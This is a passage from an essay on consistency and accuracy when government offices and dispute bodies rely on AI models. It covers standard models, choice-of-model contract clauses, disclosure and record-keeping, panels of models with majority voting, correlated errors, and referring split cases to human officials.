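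The pymetrics research shows how useful repeatable software can be. Because pymetrics' models always gave the same output for the same game results, the company could run 939 past applicants through 495 hiring models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. Nobody could have asked hundreds of human recruiters to reconsider the same people. Bommasani and colleagues found that even the least successful applicant would have received 52 recommendations.

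An office can sometimes correct a model's strictness as well. Sunkavalli adjusted the models' scores to match human scores on a small set of essays. In the worst case, the rate at which a model wrongly failed students fell from 56 to 10 percent. The adjustment corrected a model's general strictness but not its mistakes about particular essays.

All of this depends on somebody noticing the error. When two caseworkers give opposite answers about the same facts, the conflict is a sign that something may be wrong, and a standard model removes that sign. Asking the model again doesn't replace it, because Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores made them steadier but no more accurate. An office with a standard model therefore needs to have officials decide a random sample of claims without AI and compare their decisions with those made using the model. Without that check, a uniform error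 could last for years.

### When the parties choose the model

Parties to a contract could agree in advance on which model to use in a dispute. *Generative Gap Filling* proposes "choice of model" clauses, which would name the model and the procedure for resolving questions the contract does not answer. These clauses resemble those that choose which state's law or which dictionary applies. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that some courts may not enforce choice of model clauses.

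A clause that names a model has to deal with updates. When a contract refers to an industry standard without giving a date, the usual rule is that later revisions apply. Arbel and Hoffman would treat models the same way, so a clause that names only "Model X" would include its successors. Parties who wanted to freeze the version would have to say so. Either choice is risky, because a successor may favour the other party and a supplier may withdraw a frozen version.

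The clause could also change how people negotiate. Before signing, both parties could ask the model how it would fill each gap. If they liked the answer, they could leave the gap and treat the answer as part of the deal. But a party who disliked the answer might keep quiet to avoid losing the contract. Arbel and Hoffman accept that silence would then be weaker evidence of agreement, and that courts might need doctrines such as unconscionability, which lets them refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms.

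This arrangement is plausible for two companies with lawyers but much less so for a company and its customers. The company could name whichever model favours it, and a customer who clicks "accept" will not test the model. Courts should therefore be slow to enforce these clauses against consumers, unless an independent body has chosen the model. The clauses also do not help someone claiming a benefit, who has no contract with the state to negotiate.

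### Approved lists, disclosure and challenges

A Kleros article published by Wolters Kluwer proposes adapting the rules that protect parties from biased arbitrators. An institution would keep a list of approved models with known characteristics. The record of each case would identify the model and version, and a party could object if the model's known leanings created a reasonable suspicion of imbalance.

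Two caseworkers may pick different models from a list of approved models, so the list does not by itself produce equal treatment. To prevent that, the office has to approve only one model for each task. A list with several models per task can still exclude unsuitable ones, and its maintainers could publish how each listed model performs on the same set of cases.

Disclosing which model an office uses is more useful when its test results are also public. A refused claimant who learns only that the caseworker used Claude Opus 4.8 has little basis for an appeal. If the office has also published a test showing that this version refuses many more claimants who lack an employer's letter than the previous version did, the claimant can ask an appeal body to examine that point. If disclosure before a hearing would mainly help parties whose lawyers can rehearse their arguments on the model, the office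 could give every claimant free access to it.

The right to challenge a model is harder to define. An arbitrator who owns shares in one of the companies has an obvious conflict of interest, but a model that rarely rules for customers may be biased or may have seen mostly weak complaints. A fair challenge would need an independent judgment of those complaints, such as decisions by experienced officials who had not seen the model's answers. The Kleros paper leaves open who could bring a challenge and on what grounds.

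### What a reproducible record contains

Disclosure and challenges both depend on good records. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that ordinary chat windows are poor at keeping them. A chat window shows one answer at a time and hides how much the answer might vary. A judge who wants to preserve a conversation usually has to copy it by hand.

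| What the record should contain | What a copied chat usually contains |
|---|---|
| Exact version and time of each request | A product or model name |
| Full prompt, including any standing instructions | What the official typed |
| Settings, such as temperature | Nothing |
| Documents, web pages and earlier chats that the model used | Sometimes a link or file name |
| Every answer, including repeated runs | The answers the official chose to copy |

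The last row matters because an official who asks five times and saves only the answer they like leaves a misleading record. Arbel and Hoffman would require any party who presents a model's answer in court to disclose similar details, including whether the model could search the web or use past chats. The other party could then repeat the query or try a different one.

In *Snell*, Judge Newsom was unusually open and published his questions and the chatbots' answers in an appendix to his opinion, but Nielsen and colleagues could not determine exactly when he had asked the questions. Google had also replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the court issued its decision. In March 2025 the researchers asked two models ten times each whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice. Gemini 1.5 leaned towards no all ten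 times, whereas Bard had answered that it was a matter of opinion.

ChainForge is a free program that sends the same prompt to several models as many times as the user wants. It saves the prompts and answers in a timestamped file that other people can open, and can export the answers to a spreadsheet. An agency could build the same functions into its own system so caseworkers would not have to save anything themselves.

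Once a supplier withdraws a model, nobody can run it again, even with a complete record of its earlier use. Bard is no longer available, so the researchers could not ask it about the trampoline again to find out whether its one recorded answer was typical. Ten answers saved at the time would have given them a much better idea.

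## Panels of models and referral to a person

An office that relies on one standard model never learns when another model would have answered differently, but it could find out by giving every file to several models. For the warehouse workers' claims, it might use three models from different companies, run each one five times per claim, and count each model's most common answer as its vote. If the three votes match, the caseworker receives the shared answer as advice. If they split, the caseworker can follow the majority, or the office can refer the claim to an experienced official who decides it personally.

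### Repeated runs and different models

Running one model several times and taking the majority answer makes the result more consistent, but it does not change which answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model's answer is in a claimant's favour in 30 percent of runs. Two caseworkers who each run it once will get different answers 42 percent of the time. If each runs it nine times and takes the majority, they will differ only 18 percent of the time, and both will usually get an answer against the claimant.

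Taking the majority of repeated runs can therefore increase disagreement between officials who use different models. In the earlier example, model A favours the claimant in 90 percent of runs and model B in 30 percent, so single runs of the two models disagree 66 percent of the time. Majorities of nine runs disagree about 90 percent of the time, because model A's majority almost always favours the claimant and model B's usually does not.

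Running the same model several times also does little to correct its mistakes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, such as judging whether evidence supports a claim. The majority vote from three runs of a model was barely better than a single run, because a model that got a question wrong once usually got it wrong again.

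Different models can correct each other's mistakes, at least in mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model write 12 solutions to each of 30 competition problems. The most common of the 12 answers was right 36.7 percent of the time. When Liu instead picked the answer favoured by a panel of models from different companies, each of which had solved the problem separately, accuracy rose to 56.7 percent. On graduate science questions, the panel's advantage was only 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

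Liu's explanation is that wrong answers to a maths problem scatter over many numbers, while correct answers are all the same and so accumulate votes. A decision to grant or refuse benefit has only two answers. If one is legally wrong, every mistaken model votes for it, so a panel is likely to help less than it does in mathematics.

### What voting does for consistency

Suppose the two caseworkers each draw models at random from a large pool in which 70 percent of models give an answer that favours the claimant. If each uses one model, they get different answers with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 percent. If each uses the majority answer from a panel of three, the chance that it favours the claimant is 78.4 percent, the sum of the chances that all three answers do (0.7³ = 0.343) and that exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). Two such panels disagree with probability 2 × 0.784 × 0.216,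 or about 34 percent.

| Share of models that favour the claimant | Disagreement with one model each | With panels of three | With panels of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 42% | 34% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Majority voting by a panel of models almost eliminates disagreement on claims where most models already agree. It does not help when models are evenly split on a claim, because a panel of any odd size is then as likely to decide for the claimant as against.

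The calculation assumes that each caseworker draws every panel member separately and at random. A panel of three versions of Claude that always vote the same way is no steadier than a single model. Real officials would probably choose familiar products, so the table may overstate the benefit of voting.

An office can remove the variation between panels by requiring every caseworker to use the same panel. The two workers would then receive the same advice, apart from any instability that remains after the repeated runs. But a fixed panel is in effect a standard model, and it has the same risks from shared mistakes and updates.

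### Why models' votes are not independent

The traditional argument that large panels are accurate comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each voter is right more than half the time and voters make their mistakes independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Nine independent voters who are each right 80 percent of the time will have a correct majority 98 percent of the time.

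Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. Their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, so a benefit rule that many websites describe wrongly could lead several models to the same error. Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. In their larger set of 349 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

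Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much these shared errors reduce the value of a panel. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. If *n* models' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about this many independent voters:

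effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Having the models write out their reasoning first raised the correlation to 0.456.

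Hard questions can account for part of a correlation like this, as Jo and colleagues warned about earlier research. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people had disagreed, and found that it explained only 7 percent of the panel's shortfall from what independent voters would achieve. That test may have missed questions that are easy for people but hard for models.

Larger panels in other studies were worth little more. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) put similar questions to 32 models, which by the same measure were worth about two effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6. That panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful even with few effective votes.

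The evidence closest to legal work comes from Colombia. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and took a majority vote. The vote was correct on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was correct on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option, so wrong answers often outvoted correct ones.

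Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for an office that already knows which model is best. But the 15 models averaged about 75 percent on the test questions, and the vote beat 11 of them, so a panel would have protected an office that might otherwise have picked a weak model. The questions also tested the models' knowledge of Colombian law without giving them access to legal sources, which is a different task from applying a rule to a claimant's file.

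### Who picks the members

Ast, George and Dean, the Kleros authors, propose in Wolters Kluwer having panels of several models, perhaps dozens, decide disputes. Models are cheap enough for this, and the three expect a panel to average out its members' individual biases. They compare it to the popular courts of ancient Athens, where hundreds of citizens chosen by lot heard a case, which made the court harder to manipulate than a single judge.

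The experiment with the Lemon disputes shows how much a panel's result depends on which models are on it. Claude Opus 4.7 ruled for 14 customers, Opus 4.8 for 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 for 3. Because only 4 customers won under both versions of Claude, a majority vote of the three models would have produced between 4 and 7 customer wins. The panel would have overruled at least half of Opus 4.7's decisions for customers, even though that model's total was closest to the human jurors'. A majority vote removes a leaning that only one model has, whether or not it is a mistake, but keeps a leaning that most of the models share.

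A company or ministry that chooses a panel's members can influence the results while appearing to consult widely. Adding several models from one family has a similar effect. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, points out that a large family may cast many votes while adding little more information than one vote would. It proposes giving each family a single vote.

The most accurate models do not necessarily make the best panel. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and their members' answers varied more. The models removed ranked in the top six for individual accuracy, while those added ranked fifteenth or lower. The strong models had been making the same mistakes. A benefits office would need past claims with reliable answers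 to find such combinations, and might have to repeat the search after every update.

An independent body could draw a new panel at random from an approved list for each case, as the comparison with Athens suggests. Nobody could then choose the members to suit one side, but different panels could give the two warehouse workers different answers. An office that wants equal treatment should instead use the same panel for every case, chosen by someone with no stake in the results. The Kleros paper leaves open how many members a panel should have and who should maintain the pool.

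Someone also has to decide how many votes are enough. Li and Hai found that a threshold chosen to reflect the costs of the two kinds of error reduced the total cost by about 16 percent compared with a simple majority. Most of the improvement came from considering costs at all, not from their more complicated estimates of how the models' errors were related. An office that considers wrongful refusals worse than wrongful payments could advise payment when two of three votes are favourable, but advise refusal only when all three are unfavourable. This is a policy decision, so officials should make it openly and not leave it to whoever sets up the software.

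### What a vote does to reasons

A claimant who loses needs to know why, and a vote among the models may not give a coherent reason. Suppose a worker has good cause to resign only if the cut in hours was large and the worker first asked the employer to reverse it.

| | Was the cut large enough? | Did the worker ask first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Grant |
| Model B | Yes | No | Refuse |
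| Model C | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

Two of the three models recommend refusal, but for incompatible reasons. The cut was large enough according to model B, but not according to model C. Whichever model's reason the refusal letter gives, the other two models' answers contradict it. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, and it can also arise among human judges.

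The office could hold a vote on each question and then apply the rule to the answers, and the worker would then win. It has to choose in advance whether to vote on questions or on results. Otherwise, an official could pick whichever method gives the outcome they prefer. With either method, an official should write the reasons for the decision and be able to defend them without citing the number of votes.

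Letting the models discuss the case might produce a common set of reasons, but it can also hide a useful disagreement. UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025) describes a mock trial at the University of North Carolina's law school, based on a real robbery case. The models had to decide whether a teenager who stood nearby while someone else demanded money had taken part in the crime. At first ChatGPT leaned towards conviction, Claude favoured acquittal and Grok was undecided. After several rounds of discussion, all three favoured acquittal because the evidence did not prove shared intent. The judge in the real case had convicted the teenager, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. A court that saw only the models' unanimous verdict would not have known that they had initially split.

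The discussion may have improved the answer in that case, but models also tend to conform. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that in panels of three similar models, those in the minority changed their answer 25.1 percent of the time during deliberation, far more often than those in the majority. The majority view tended to prevail whether or not it was correct. An office should therefore record each model's answer before any discussion and use those answers to decide which claims to refer.

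### Referring split cases

A panel of models can decline to answer, which machine-learning researchers call abstention. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) tested abstention on medical images. They trained 1,500 models in groups of 50. The models in each group differed only in some of the random numbers used to start their training, and nearly all were too close in accuracy to tell apart statistically. Yet the choice of model within a group could change the diagnosis for between 1.2 percent of images, in one group trained on blood cells, and 50 percent, in another trained on breast ultrasounds.

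The researchers then combined two, five or ten models and gave a diagnosis only when all of them agreed. This reduced arbitrary differences in almost every test, with the exception of some on breast ultrasounds, and the diagnoses given were more accurate. However, some images received no diagnosis and would have needed a doctor's attention. These were not language models, and they differed far less from each other than products from different companies do.

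The same rule would prevent most direct conflicts between the two workers' panels. If 70 percent of models favour the claimant and each caseworker draws three, the chance that the panels reach unanimous but opposite answers is 2 × 0.343 × 0.027, or about 2 percent. On an evenly split claim it is about 3 percent, whereas majority votes would conflict half the time. But at 70 percent support, 63 percent of panels would split and lead to a referral. With separately drawn panels, the office would refer one worker's claim and not the other's 47 percent of the time. A fixed panel would largely avoid that inequality.

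Referral catches more mistakes on some tasks than on others. *ReviewMap* (2026) had three models classify 470 comments from reviews of scientific papers and compared their answers with labels chosen by people. The results below for Kohli's nine models are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| | Share of cases on which models split | Share of majority's errors found in those cases | Error rate when unanimous |
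|---|---|---|---|
| *ReviewMap*, three models | 15% | 64% | 4% |
| Kohli, nine models | 68% | 90% | 9% |

The models in *ReviewMap* disagreed on few comments, so people could check those with little work, but more than a third of the errors were in comments on which the models agreed. Kohli's panel flagged most of its errors only because its models disagreed on two thirds of the questions. A benefits office with 1,000 claims a month would have to refer about 150 at *ReviewMap*'s rate of disagreement and 680 at the rate of Kohli's panel. If each referral took an experienced official an hour, the higher rate would require 530 more hours of work a month, and people without an income would wait longer for a decision.

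### When the models agree and are wrong

Correlated errors reduce the number of referrals and increase the number of mistakes that escape them. Suppose three models each decide 80 percent of claims correctly. Liu's formula for shared errors gives the following results per 1,000 claims, using the correlation that Kohli measured:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 512 | 641 |
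| Split, so the office refers the claim | 480 | 293 |
| All three wrong | 8 | 66 |

If the models' errors were correlated, the office would refer far fewer claims to a person, but the panel would give unanimous wrong advice on eight times as many. A manager who looked only at the number of referrals might think the panel had become more reliable.

Models can agree with each other more than people do, yet combining their answers may not improve accuracy. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), models and people classified the mistakes students made in maths tutoring sessions. Agreement between the models was 0.17 to 0.19 higher on the kappa scale than agreement between two human raters before the raters discussed their differences. But the models' consensus matched the final human labels no better than the best single model did.

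Agreement between models can also be more reliable for some answers than for others. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested a rule that accepted two models' answer when they agreed and otherwise sent the patient's message to a person. The models were usually right when they agreed that a patient could manage at home, but agreement that a clinician should see the patient urgently was unreliable for all five pairs of models. A benefits office should therefore measure the error rate separately for agreed grants and agreed refusals, and might need to send every refusal to a person.

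Missing information can mislead every model on a panel. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) warns that two models may agree because both lack the same source or were trained before the same change in the law. It uses disagreement to decide what people should read first, but does not treat agreement as proof that a case is settled. A benefits office with a panel would therefore still need officials to make random checks, as it would with a standard model.

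### What the person adds

Najera and colleagues want disagreement between models to direct human review of public comments, and they would keep each model's interpretation instead of combining them by vote. To see how a person might use the models' answers, they had an annotator first label the main argument in 40 comments without any model's label. The annotator then saw four models' labels, with supporting quotations, and could keep the original label, adopt a model's or write a new one.

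The annotator revised 21 of the 40 labels. Twelve revisions moved towards an interpretation that a model had already given, and nine introduced an interpretation that neither the annotator nor the models had given in the first round. For example, the annotator first labelled one comment as an argument about the health of less affluent people. A passage quoted by a model suggested that this was too narrow, so the annotator changed the label to the health of the general population. The models could also revise their labels. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each changed nine and never introduced a new interpretation.

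These revisions suggest that seeing several answers can lead a person to reread a text, not merely choose among the answers. But the experiment had only one annotator, and it did not measure whether the revised labels were better or how many the annotator would have changed just by rereading the comments. Some of the 12 moves towards the models' interpretations could reflect automation bias. An office could reduce that risk by having the official record a provisional decision before seeing the models' answers, as the annotator did.

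Referring cases to a person when a panel of models disagrees gives people the cases they judge least consistently. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three trained human coders repeat text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the human coders. If benefit claims are similar, a split panel identifies hard cases well, but the official who receives one has no special way of knowing the right answer.

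Suppose models and officials both split evenly on whether a one-third cut in hours is good cause. If two workers' claims go to separately drawn panels, and a different official decides each claim when its panel splits, the workers still receive different results half the time. If 70 percent of both models and officials favour the claimant, the results differ 34 percent of the time, the same rate as under a majority vote of three models. Referral may produce more careful decisions and better reasons, but it doesn't by itself make the decisions more equal.

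To treat the workers alike, the office has to refer the disputed question once for all the claims. A small group of senior officials could decide whether a one-third cut is good cause, publish its reasons and apply the answer to every similar claim, subject to appeal. Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying a vague coding rule increased agreement both among people and between people and models, so a clear ruling could also reduce later referrals. A general ruling cannot settle disputes about one person's facts, such as whether a worker asked for the hours back, and two careful officials may still reach different conclusions about them.
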